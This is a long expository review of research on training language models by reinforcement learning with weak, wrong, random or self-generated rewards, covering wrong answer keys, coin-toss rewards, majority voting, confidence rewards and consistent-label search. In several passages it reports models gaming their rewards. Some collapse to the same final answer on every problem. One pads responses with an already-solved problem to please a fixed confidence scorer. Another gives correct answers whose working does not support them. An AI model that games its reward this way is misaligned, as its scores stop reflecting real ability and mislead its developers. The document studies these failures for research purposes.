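Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, also used wrong answer keys, and found large differences between models. In sets of up to 2,048 problems, they replaced a share of the keys with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30 per cent of the keys wrong, most models did about as well as with correct ones. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70 per cent wrong. Llama models did worse on the same subjects once 50 per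 cent were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles.

Rahman and colleagues trace the difference to how quickly the training reward stops rising. They define the *saturation step* as the first update at which the average training reward reaches 99 per cent of its highest value in the run, and the *pre-saturation gain* as the improvement on a benchmark up to that step. When they trained models on eight problems with correct keys, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to saturate and gained 29.7 points on MATH-500, while Llama-3.2-3B took 55 steps and gained 10.8, and neither improved much after saturation.

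Their explanation is that Llama memorised the answers. Its training reward in mathematics rose almost as fast with wrong answer keys as with correct ones, which is what memorising would produce. They also had a language model judge whether the working in each response supported the answer. For many of Llama's correct answers in mathematics, the working didn't support the answer. Llama's responses were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of exploration wasn't the problem.

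The saturation step helps spot a run that has stopped learning, but it doesn't rank models reliably. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which lacks the specialised mathematical training, saturated at step 170 and gained 32.1 points on MATH-500, slightly more than the specialised model. A developer also needs the whole run to calculate the saturation step.

To test the explanation, Rahman and colleagues trained the base Llama-3.2-3B model on 52 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of mathematical text, and then on 43,500 problems with fully worked reasoning, before the trial-and-error stage. The model then improved when 70 per cent of the answer keys were wrong, when it had only eight training problems, and when the reward was based on majority votes. The standard version of Llama, tuned to follow instructions, had stayed the same or got worse in all three settings.

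They conclude that the worked reasoning was necessary and that the mathematical text amplified its effect. Their results with wrong keys fit this conclusion less well than their results in the other two settings. With wrong keys, worked reasoning without the mathematical text brought no meaningful improvement, while the mathematical text followed by bare solutions brought a modest one. The mathematical text therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the worked reasoning for tolerating wrong keys.

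Before Llama was trained with the wrong answer keys, it had already been trained on tens of thousands of correct solutions, because Rahman and colleagues had kept only worked examples whose final answers were right. In Braine's terms, it had plenty of positive evidence. The experiment shows that good examples can make up for a poor correctness signal, but it doesn't show that a model can learn without either.

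Rahman and colleagues also replaced the answer keys with rewards computed from the models' own outputs. One reward favoured the answer that most of the model's attempts agreed on, and the other favoured responses in which the model was confident. Majority voting gave lasting gains only to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Qwen2.5-3B improved at science for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output. Rewarding confidence led to collapse in every setting. Unlike an answer key, even a wrong one, a majority vote changes as the model changes, so a mistake that becomes more common also becomes more likely to win the vote.

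### Comparing the results

Rahman and colleagues and Zhu and Kang used almost the same kind of wrong key on related models, but Rahman and colleagues report that training is robust to the errors, while Zhu and Kang report that the errors are destructive. Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Suppose a model scores 50 before training, 78 after training on correct keys and 73 after training on keys of which half are wrong. Training with the wrong keys included still gives 82 per cent of the gain, but the final score is 5 points lower. Rahman and colleagues mostly ask whether training still helps, and Zhu and Kang ask whether it helps as much as it could. The stated error rates may also not be comparable. If a sixth of Rahman and colleagues' wrong keys were in fact right, as in the set that Zhu and Kang cleaned, their stated error rate of 70 per cent would really be about 58 per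 cent.

The conflict between Zhu and Kang and the studies of random errors is easier to resolve. Gupta and Joshi point out that random flips differ from a model's own repeated mistakes. If there are not too many random flips, right answers still earn more reward on average than wrong ones. A wrong answer key gives right answers less reward on every attempt. Errors that the model can trigger are even worse, because training makes them more frequent.

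This account rests on a narrow set of experiments. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. No experiment in this section compares all three kinds of error on the same model and task at the same error rate, with both the untrained model and clean training as baselines. Such an experiment would show how much of the variation in results comes from the kind of error.

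It is also unclear how much of the harm from wrong keys comes from rewarding wrong answers and how much from having fewer correct keys. Training a third copy of the model without the mislabelled problems would separate the two effects. Rahman and colleagues' Qwen models learned about as much mathematics from eight problems as from 2,048 by the time the smaller run saturated. If Zhu and Kang's larger Qwen model behaves the same way, losing half its problems would do little harm, and most of the damage must come from rewarding wrong answers. A developer with a doubtful answer key would then do better to discard the suspect problems than to keep them for a larger training set.

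## Experiments with random or wholly wrong rewards

Partly corrupted rewards still carry some information about which answers are right. Some researchers have removed that information by rewarding responses at random, and others have rewarded only wrong answers. If a model still improves, it can't have learned the right answers from the reward, so the improvement must have another source.

### Gains from a coin toss

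Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on the same kind of problems with five different rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4 per cent of MATH-500. The table shows how this score changed after 300 steps of GRPO.

| Reward | What earns it | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the true answer | +29.1 |
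| Majority vote | Matching the untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| Wrong answer | Matching a wrong answer that the model often gives | +24.1 |
| Coin toss | Luck | +21.4 |
| Format | Putting any answer in the box that the prompt asks for | +13.8 |

Even rewarding answers at random one time in a thousand eventually brought a similar gain. But models from other families, Llama and OLMo, mostly stayed level or got worse when rewarded at random or for wrong answers. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. On AIME 2025, a competition whose questions are newer than the models, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

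Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to how the model wrote its solutions. Before training, 65 per cent of its MATH-500 answers contained Python code, although it could not run code and made up the output. Of the answers with code, 60.9 per cent were right, compared with 28.0 per cent of the others. Coin-toss training raised the share with code to 95.6 per cent. If both accuracies had stayed the same, that shift would have produced roughly half of the observed gain, raising the overall score to about 59.5 per cent. A drop in repetition may help explain the rest, since rewarding the model for not repeating itself also raised its accuracy.

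Shao and colleagues also made models begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 15.0 points without any training, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, writing code without running it had severely reduced accuracy. Strengthening an existing behaviour therefore helps only when the behaviour suits the model and the task.

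### Did clipping supply the signal?

A coin toss rewards right and wrong responses equally often, so J is zero and every response has an expected advantage of zero. This holds even if most of the rewarded responses are right, because most of the penalised ones will then be right too. Shao and colleagues proposed that the model still moved towards code because of clipping, the safeguard against large updates.

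As with marks inverted at random, clipping pulls a token's probability back once it has moved past a set limit, here 20 per cent. A token that starts with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never pushes it down. For a token that starts at 0.02, the limit is only 0.024. Clipping therefore restricts the growth of common choices less than that of rare ones, and code was a common choice for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

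When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards brought no improvement on average, though individual runs varied greatly and some reached high accuracy. The researchers also prevented clipping by changing the batch sizes in two ways, but those runs made only an eighth as many updates, so they had less opportunity to improve.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the explanation, arguing that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the model's entropy (how widely it spreads its probability) and do not supply a useful learning signal. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe the 2025 paper's alternative explanation, which is that a more accurate model produces fewer wrong responses, so random rewards go to wrong responses less often.

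Mao and colleagues also found large gains where clipping had no effect. They trained OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on arithmetic word problems with coin-toss rewards. In one set of 55 runs, no token's probability ever left the permitted range, yet the score in one of the coin-toss runs rose from 16.0 to 85.5 per cent. Such a gain therefore does not require clipping, though clipping may still make gains more common in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In the 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues still attribute the gains to clipping and say that large gains from random rewards need not reflect real improvements in capability.

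### Prompts and leaked test problems

Some of the gain required no training. When Shao and colleagues put a paragraph of Latin-like placeholder text before each problem, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 68.8 per cent, almost as high as after training with coin-toss rewards. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the standard chat template, which wraps a question in the markers of a conversation, substantially lowered the base model's score. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to the level it reached without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object more generally that training should at least beat better prompting, which is free.

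Wu and colleagues then tested whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already been trained on MATH-500. They gave it the first 60 per cent of each problem and let it continue. It reproduced the rest exactly 54.6 per cent of the time, and gave the right answer to 53.6 per cent of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none exactly and answered 2 per cent correctly. This contrast is hard to explain unless MATH-500 problems and their solutions were in Qwen's training data.

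Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic expressions with random numbers and operations, so that the model could not rely on memory. Correct rewards brought steady gains. Coin-toss rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Inverted rewards, given to all answers except the right ones, quickly destroyed the model's ability.

They conclude that leakage explains the gains on MATH-500. The evidence that the problems leaked is strong, but the arithmetic experiment doesn't isolate the effect of leakage. A typical item requires a long chain of operations, with an answer such as 8586.00036544592. A change of format or method that helps with competition problems may do little for such a calculation, whether or not the model has seen it before.

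*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorised answers inside the network. According to Mao and colleagues, the paper argues that middle layers retrieve an answer and later layers adapt to it. But its tests treat a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes part of the conclusion, because the model could also have got the question right by changing its method.

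### Wrong keys and random keys

The 24.1-point gain from wrong answers came from a dataset in which at least 16 per cent of the "wrong" answers were right. When Zhu and Kang cleaned the dataset and trained the same model only on answers that really were wrong, it did no better than a model rewarded only for format. This fits one of Shao and colleagues' suggestions, that rewarding matches to a wrong answer works partly as a format reward, because a response can match only if the checker can find an answer in it.

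Even after training on wrong answer keys, the model solved more problems than before when it had one attempt at each. When it had several attempts, it solved up to 6.1 per cent fewer than before, so training had reduced the range of problems it could solve at all.

Zhu and Kang also tried random answer keys, giving each problem a random whole number between 1 and 1,000 as its "correct" answer. Accuracy ended 6.7 to 27.8 per cent below the starting model, even though they stopped training early to limit the collapse. This is compatible with the coin-toss result because a random key is different from a random reward. For 17 × 24, a random key might reward only the answer 613, while a coin toss is equally likely to reward any answer, including the correct one, 408.

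| Reward | When 408 earns it | When a wrong answer earns it | On the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | Half the time | Half the time | A new toss |
| Random key, such as 731 | Never | Only if the answer is 731 | The same key |
| The model's own mistake as key, such as 398 | Never | Only if the answer is 398 | The same key |
| Inverted mark | Never | Always | The same rule |

If none of the model's 16 answers is 731, they all get zero and the problem has no effect on training. If one of them is, its advantage is +3.87 and each of the others, including every 408, gets −0.26. A random key therefore almost never rewards the right answer and occasionally penalises it, whereas a coin toss gives every answer the same chance of reward. This bias probably accounts for some of the collapse. Zhu and Kang also used a learning rate ten times that of Shao and colleagues, which could have made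 the collapse worse.

### Coin tosses on new problems

Mao and colleagues' arithmetic problems came from templates filled with new numbers, so the model could not have memorised the answers to the test. OLMo-2's developers have released checkpoints, saved versions of the model from throughout its training. It first learned from 3.9 trillion tokens of mostly web text (pretraining), then from a smaller, selected mixture with more material aimed at particular tasks (mid-training). Mao and colleagues trained 37 of these checkpoints for 500 steps each, with four runs per checkpoint that rewarded correct answers and eight that rewarded coin tosses. Three checkpoints illustrate the pattern they found:

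| Checkpoint | Accuracy before | Mean gain, correct answers | Mean gain, coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | 0.5% | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| End of pretraining | 2.5% | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| Start of mid-training | 13.5% | +85.9 | +26.8 |

They call these stages dormant, receptive and autodidactic (self-taught). The stages differ in the model's *reachability*, the highest expected score that further training can attain from a checkpoint, given limits on the method, the information supplied and the amount of training. Current accuracy is a poor guide to reachability. Two pretraining checkpoints both scored 3.5 per cent, but when Mao and colleagues rewarded correct answers, the best run from the earlier checkpoint reached 8.5 per cent and the best from the later one reached 55 per cent.

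Results in the third stage were much less consistent than its name suggests. The eight coin-toss runs from the start of mid-training ended at 2.5, 5.0, 16.0, 17.5, 59.0, 67.5, 77.0 and 77.5 per cent, so no run's gain was close to the mean of 26.8 points. That mean was also the largest at any checkpoint. Across the twelve mid-training checkpoints, the mean change was as low as −11.8 points and exceeded 10 at only three. Over all 96 mid-training runs, accuracy rose by an average of about 3.7 points, but 55 runs ended below their starting score. The best run reached 89.5 per cent. Many improvements were temporary. Of the 35 runs that scored at least 50 per cent at some evaluation, only 15 finished with at least that score.

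Those 15 scores also depend on lenient marking, which accepts a correct number almost anywhere in the response. When Mao and colleagues required the answer on a separate line in the requested form, all 15 fell below 50 per cent. The model still produced more correct numbers under lenient marking, but some of the change was in how it presented its answers.

Leaked answers can't explain these gains, but familiarity with the type of problem may, because OLMo-2's mid-training data included many school mathematics problems like those in the test. Coin-toss rewards also produced large gains late in the mid-training of OLMo-3, a newer model, but at none of the four checkpoints of the smaller SmolLM2.

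### Same responses, different learners

To separate the effect of the learner from that of the responses it learns from, Mao and colleagues generated one set of responses with the last pretraining checkpoint and another with the first mid-training checkpoint. They rewarded each response by coin toss, then trained each checkpoint on both sets with the same rewards. They repeated this 16 times.

| Who wrote the responses | Who learned from them | Mean gain, in points | Best final score |
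|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The two learners in each comparison saw the same number of wrong answers rewarded by luck, so that number can't explain why the mid-training checkpoint gained more. The number might help explain why both learners gained more from the mid-training checkpoint's responses. The method also used no clipping.

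The difference in mean gains is uncertain because a few very successful runs produce much of it. None of Mao and colleagues' preplanned tests of gains was statistically significant. The only significant result was that, on responses from the pretraining checkpoint, the mid-training learner's score changed more, counting both rises and falls.

The results also depend on the scoring rule. After answering, the models often invented another question, and the marking software sometimes took its number from that text. When Mao and colleagues counted only the text before the next question, the pretraining checkpoint began at 41.5 per cent and the mid-training one at 14.5, reversing their order. The mid-training checkpoint still improved, to 38 or 39 per cent on average, while the pretraining checkpoint, which had made small gains under the original rule, fell to 29 or 21.

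### Training on gibberish

The effect of coin-toss training also depended on the prompts. Mao and colleagues took the last mid-training checkpoint, which scored 20.5 per cent, and replaced every training question with random tokens. In one condition they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, and in the other they made the whole prompt gibberish. They ran each condition 32 times and tested the model on real problems.

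With the instruction, the best run ended at 68.5 per cent. Four runs gained more than 10 points, but eight ended at 5 per cent or below, and the mean fell to 17.5 per cent. Without the instruction, every score recorded during training stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent. Half of the runs with the instruction rose or fell by more than 10 points, while none of the runs without it did. The experiment gives good evidence that the instruction made the model more changeable, but much weaker evidence that it made improvement more likely, since the difference between four successful runs and none could easily be chance.

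Real questions did no better than gibberish with the instruction. Three of 32 runs gained more than 10 points, and the mean fell to 14.0 per cent. The model evidently didn't need to practise on solvable problems to make such a large gain. The instruction may have been enough to elicit the model's usual way of writing out a solution, which the random updates then strengthened or damaged.

### What a model learns from a coin toss

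Mao and colleagues prove that coin-toss rewards contain no information about which answers are correct. Two training runs with the same starting model, prompts, random choices and coin tosses are identical at every step, even if the answer key gives 17 × 24 as 408 in one and 398 in the other, because training never uses the key. So if accuracy rises, the knowledge behind the rise did not come from the reward.

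Rewards assigned by coin toss still change the model. Each update strengthens some responses and weakens others. These changes average to zero over all possible tosses, but they may not cancel in a single run, so the model drifts. The drift affects the responses the model tends to produce. A model that already has a good method but uses it inconsistently may drift towards using it nearly every time, or may lose it.

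This is learning only in a limited sense. The model's behaviour changes and sometimes becomes more accurate, but nothing steers it towards accuracy or keeps it accurate. Researchers still need an answer key to pick the best run. Mao and colleagues point out that choosing one run from eight conveys at most three bits of information. But a single bit is enough to choose between an excellent model and a useless one, so a best score of 89.5 per cent partly reflects feedback given after training.

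The nativist reply to Braine was that children can manage without correction because they already know much about what a language can be like. The coin-toss experiments support a similar reply for language models, since the model must already have had the mathematical ability before the tosses began. But the model acquired that ability from a huge amount of text, which is positive evidence, rather than from an inborn constraint. The nativist reply also has to explain why nearly all children succeed, but coin tosses brought OLMo-2 to 50 per cent or more in only 15 of 96 mid-training runs. Rewarding correct answers brought it above 90 per cent in 45 of 48 runs from the same checkpoints.

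## Experiments in which the model supplies its own reward

Unlike a coin toss, a model's own outputs often carry information about which answers are right. An answer that a model reaches in most of its attempts, or with little uncertainty, is more likely to be right than one it reaches only occasionally. Several methods use this tendency to produce a *self-generated reward*, so training requires problems but no answer key.

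### Rewarding the commonest answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the same problems that will be used to test it, but without their answers. For each problem, the method works like this:

1. Sample 64 responses and extract the final answer from each.
2. Treat the commonest answer as correct.
3. Give a reward of 1 to responses with that answer and 0 to the rest.
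4. Update the model with GRPO, using 32 of the 64 responses.
5. Vote again with the updated model the next time the problem comes up.

The winning answer in such a majority vote often has far fewer than half the votes. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after training. AMC, like AIME, is a mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
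|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

For comparison, Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the true answers. Its accuracy rose along nearly the same curve as with voting.

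The low starting scores probably make the gains look more like new mathematical skill than they are. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9 per cent of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3 per cent of the medium-difficulty ones. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072, and training on those problems cut the average to 624. Many of the early responses probably ran on until the software cut them off. Voting discourages this, because a response without a final answer can't match the winning answer. Wu and colleagues also found strong evidence that MATH-500 was in Qwen's training data. Llama's gains are smaller but harder to attribute to leaked problems.

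### When the vote is right

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive what voting does to a single problem. Let p be the probability of the winning answer, and β the price of moving away from the current model. If training ran to its optimum after each vote, the new probability would be

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Real updates move the model in the same direction, but only part of the way. Suppose two models both answer 17 × 24 correctly 40 per cent of the time. No single wrong answer makes up more than 10 per cent of the first model's attempts, while the second model gives the wrong answer 398 in 45 per cent of its attempts. If β = 1 and each vote has enough samples for the most likely answer to win, the probabilities change as follows.

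| Round | Scattered errors: 408 | Shared error: 408 | Shared error: 398 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 45% |
| 1 | 64% | 23% | 69% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 86% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 94% |

The two models start with the same accuracy, but one learns the right answer while training reinforces the other's error. Voting therefore works when a model's errors are spread across many different answers. Chance also matters when the top two answers are almost equally common. In a vote of 64, the second model would choose the right answer, 408, about three times in ten, and the first update would then favour it.

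He and colleagues prove that the probability of the answer that wins the first vote approaches 1, whether that answer is right or wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proposition. He and colleagues assume that the winner never changes and that every update strengthens it, but in real training, practice on other problems can change which answer wins. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have lacked a formal framework for predicting when such votes are reliable.

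Zuo and colleagues offer another explanation for progress on hard problems, which they call a "lucky hit". Even when the vote chooses a wrong answer, a response with a different wrong answer correctly earns zero. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the vote chose the right answer for only 37 per cent of problems, yet 92 per cent of individual rewards were right, because most responses were wrong and differed from the winning answer.

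Even when most rewards are correct, the update can move the model away from the right answer. Suppose that of 16 answers to 17 × 24, three are 398, two are 408 and the other eleven all differ. The vote picks 398, so only those three answers are rewarded. The eleven correctly get zero, so 69 per cent of the rewards are right. But the update gives each 398 an advantage of +2.08 and each 408 an advantage of −0.48, which moves the model away from 408. J is negative because some wrong answers are accepted and no right ones are. Lucky hits limit how many wrong answers get rewarded, but the model can only be moved towards right answers by problems where the vote is right.

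Yu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that very common answers are mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong, while correctness is hardest to predict for answers of medium frequency. They argue that GRPO makes the resulting false signals worse by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the most common answer has a share m of the votes, each response that agrees with it gets an advantage of √((1 − m)/m). This is 3.0 when m is 0.1 and 0.33 when m is 0.9, so individual responses are reinforced most strongly where agreement is weakest. When Yu and colleagues removed this normalisation, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score rose from 15.8 to 20.6 on AIME 2024 and from 73.0 to 75.0 on MATH-500.

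But their explanation is incomplete, because dividing by the standard deviation amplifies near-unanimous votes as much as weak ones. It multiplies the whole group's update by 1/√(m(1 − m)), which is the same for a share of 0.1 as for 0.9. Yu and colleagues' full method raised this model's average on three benchmarks from 45.9 to 52.9, but only 1.1 points of that gain came from discarding doubtful responses and fixing the advantages. The rest came from a final stage in which the model imitated its own winning answers.

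### Rewarding confidence

Confidence rewards need only the model's probabilities, whereas voting needs short answers that a program can compare. Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and the entropy of that distribution, −Σ p log p, measures its uncertainty. With two options, the entropy is 0.69 if they are equally likely and 0.06 if one has a probability of 99 per cent. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents RENT, which rewards responses with low average entropy. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) presents Intuitor, which rewards *self-certainty*, a measure of how far the model's distribution is from giving every token the same probability.

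Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems with different rewards. The table shows its accuracy in per cent on two sets of mathematics problems and two programming tests.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Commonest answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
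| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding the model for self-certainty worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers in mathematics, and better in programming, which was not part of this training. Zhao and colleagues link the programming result to longer reasoning, since the model began to explain its approach before writing code. Almost all the improvement in mathematics came within the first ten updates, after which the model scored 81.1 per cent on GSM8K and 61.8 per cent on MATH-500, slightly above its final scores.

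When rewarded for its own confidence, the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.2 to 71.1 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 74.7 per cent with correct rewards. Before training it had answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, so much of the gain came from learning to respond to the prompt at all. The model is very unlikely to have learned school arithmetic from a reward based on its own confidence.

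Prabhudesai and colleagues compared RENT with voting, self-certainty and random rewards on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's average score on five benchmarks was 50.2 per cent before training, 52.8 after training with random rewards, 55.5 with self-certainty, 55.9 with voting and 57.7 with RENT. Rewarding the model for putting its answer in the requested format also gave an average of 52.8, and the scores were within half a point of those for random rewards on every benchmark. So this model learned something from rewards for confidence that it did not learn from random or format rewards.

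The ranking of the three informative rewards is less certain. RENT's lead over voting comes entirely from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, and without it their averages are practically equal. Except on GSM8K, the model trained on the same problems used to test it. No run used correct rewards, so the comparison doesn't show how much of their benefit RENT captures.

### Collapse under longer training

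A model can earn the full reward for agreement by giving the same answer to every problem. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found that prolonged training can lead to this. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with voting and tested it on competition problems it had not practised. With two of the three training sets, its best score matched that of a model rewarded for correct answers. With the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 harder problems, it did as well as the other model at first, but its score peaked at around 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model rewarded for correct answers kept improving. After the collapse, it wrote almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem.

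Rahman and colleagues give an example from Qwen2.5-3B, one of the models whose prior training was too weak for voting to bring lasting gains. When asked to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. All its other attempts also ended in 0, so the response earned full reward.

Shafayat and colleagues found ways to delay or avoid the collapse. Stopping training at the peak worked, but they needed a small set of problems with known answers to find the peak, and those answers are a correctness signal. Training on the easiest third of the problems also helped, even when they chose those problems by how strongly the model's answers agreed. It also helped to take all the votes from the original model and keep the resulting labels fixed, because a model that answers 0 to everything then gets no reward on a problem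 labelled 68.4.

Keeping the scorer fixed had the opposite effect when the reward was confidence. When Zhao and colleagues scored responses with an unchanging copy of the original model, the trained model learned to raise its score by appending a second problem that it had already solved. Accuracy collapsed after about 100 updates. Training stayed stable when the scorer changed along with the model. A fixed confidence scorer rewards any text it can easily predict, even if the text is unrelated to the question, whereas a fixed vote specifies one answer to each problem.

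That stability may not last in longer runs. He et al. tested voting and four confidence rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and found that accuracy eventually fell under nearly every setting. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made answers too short, because each extra token lowers that probability, while rewarding low average entropy led to repetition. Accuracy declined more slowly with voting and self-certainty, but even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) also questions whether rewarding average self-certainty can sustain improvement, and proposes using such feedback selectively.

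He and colleagues found that voting on 128 problems or fewer did not lead to collapse within 600 steps, but voting on 512 or more did. With only a few problems, the model's answers to each one soon agree, and the updates stop. With thousands, the model keeps reaching problems on which its answers differ, and giving the same answer to every problem becomes the easiest way to remove the disagreement. This helps explain why test-time training, which uses small sets, has looked safer than training on large ones.

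Small sets also show that an improved score may depend little on the votes. He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's vote was almost always wrong. Training reinforced those errors, yet accuracy rose on two other sets of problems. The improvement can't have come from right answers to the 32 problems, so it must have come from something more general, such as a change in format or method like those behind some of the gains from coin tosses.

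The step at which voting collapses might help developers choose a model. Across seven models, He and colleagues found that later collapse predicted larger gains from training with correct rewards. Measuring collapse requires an answer key, because they define it as the point where fewer than 1 per cent of the rewards agree with the true ones. They nevertheless say that this test needs no true answers.

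Training kept working for longer when the model checked its answers instead of voting on them. In a number puzzle called Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and checking a solution is much easier than finding one. He and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B mark its own solutions, and its accuracy rose from just over 60 to more than 80 per cent. The untuned version of the model, which follows instructions less reliably, learned with only one of the two checking prompts. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses outside tools to overturn popular wrong answers, so the reward no longer comes only from the model.

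### Rewarding structure or another model's approval

SARL, a method from Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), ignores the final answer and rewards the way the reasoning is organised. The software splits the model's reasoning into steps and groups similar steps, so that all the calculations might form one group and all the checks another. It then draws a link between two groups whenever a step from one directly follows a step from the other. The reward is

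½C + 1/(1 + L),

where C measures how often a group's neighbours are themselves linked, and L is the average number of links between two groups. If planning, calculating and checking are all linked to each other, C and L are both 1 and the reward is 1. If the model only goes from planning to calculating to checking, C is 0 and L is 4/3, so the reward is 0.43. A response can earn full marks for moving back and forth between three kinds of step and still get the sum wrong.

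Wang and colleagues report that SARL exceeds training on correct answers. On Qwen3-4B, with GRPO, the scores in per cent were:

| Reward | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 | Minerva | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 31.67 | 82.81 | 90.10 | 53.45 | 64.51 |
| Correct answer | 46.67 | 84.38 | 93.15 | 62.45 | 71.66 |
| Commonest answer (TTRL) | 42.91 | 86.56 | 93.15 | 61.86 | 71.12 |
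| Structure (SARL) | 45.83 | 87.50 | 93.30 | 61.99 | 72.16 |

SARL's half-point lead depends on AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems. Averaged over the other three sets, correct rewards score slightly higher. The results support the claim that SARL roughly matches correct rewards on this one model, but they don't show that structure is the reason. Three very different rewards produced averages within about a point of each other, so much of the gain may come from something they share. A run with random rewards would have tested that.

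Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, reward a response when a second, separately trained model finds it predictable. The second model doesn't share all of the first one's errors, so it can penalise some mistakes that the first makes consistently. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to follow everyday instructions and had two large language models judge the replies. The trained models beat their original versions in 52.5 to 71.4 per cent of comparisons. When the second model was a randomly initialised network, one of the trained models still won 55.8 per cent of its comparisons, compared with 70.0 per cent with the best second model.

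This experiment didn't include training with correct rewards, so it can't show that the method works as well. Gorbett and Shirazi claim that their model matches one trained by DPO on preference data, but it won only 44 per cent of direct comparisons with that model. The second model had already been tuned to follow instructions, so the reward also draws on whatever feedback that model received in its own training.

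### Searching for consistent labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a model's knowledge to label data, for example to mark solutions as right or wrong. They look for a set of labels that fit together, scoring each set by

U = α Σ log P(label | its example, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions.

The first term is high if the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels all follow one concept. By itself, this term would favour labelling everything "true". The second term prevents that by applying simple rules, such as that 408 and 398 can't both be the answer to the same problem.

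The search starts from about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, uses the model to find the most likely label given the others, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises, and occasionally if U falls, so that it doesn't get stuck early. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

This method matched training on the true labels for judging mathematical solutions and common misconceptions. It beat training on crowdworkers' labels for judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. Wen and colleagues thought the results too good to be true, so they repeated the search on files with the true labels removed, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code. In another task, the model guessed which of two blog posts a man had written and was right 80 per cent of the time. Human annotators were right an estimated 60 per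 cent of the time, so training on their labels would have limited the model's accuracy.

They also built a case in which the method should fail. They decided that poems mentioning the sun were better, but told the model only to pick the better poem. It did no better than chance. The model had no way to know about this preference, and making its labels more consistent could not reveal it. A child faces a similar difficulty with arbitrary conventions of English, because "donated the museum a painting" contains no inconsistency that would show it is wrong.

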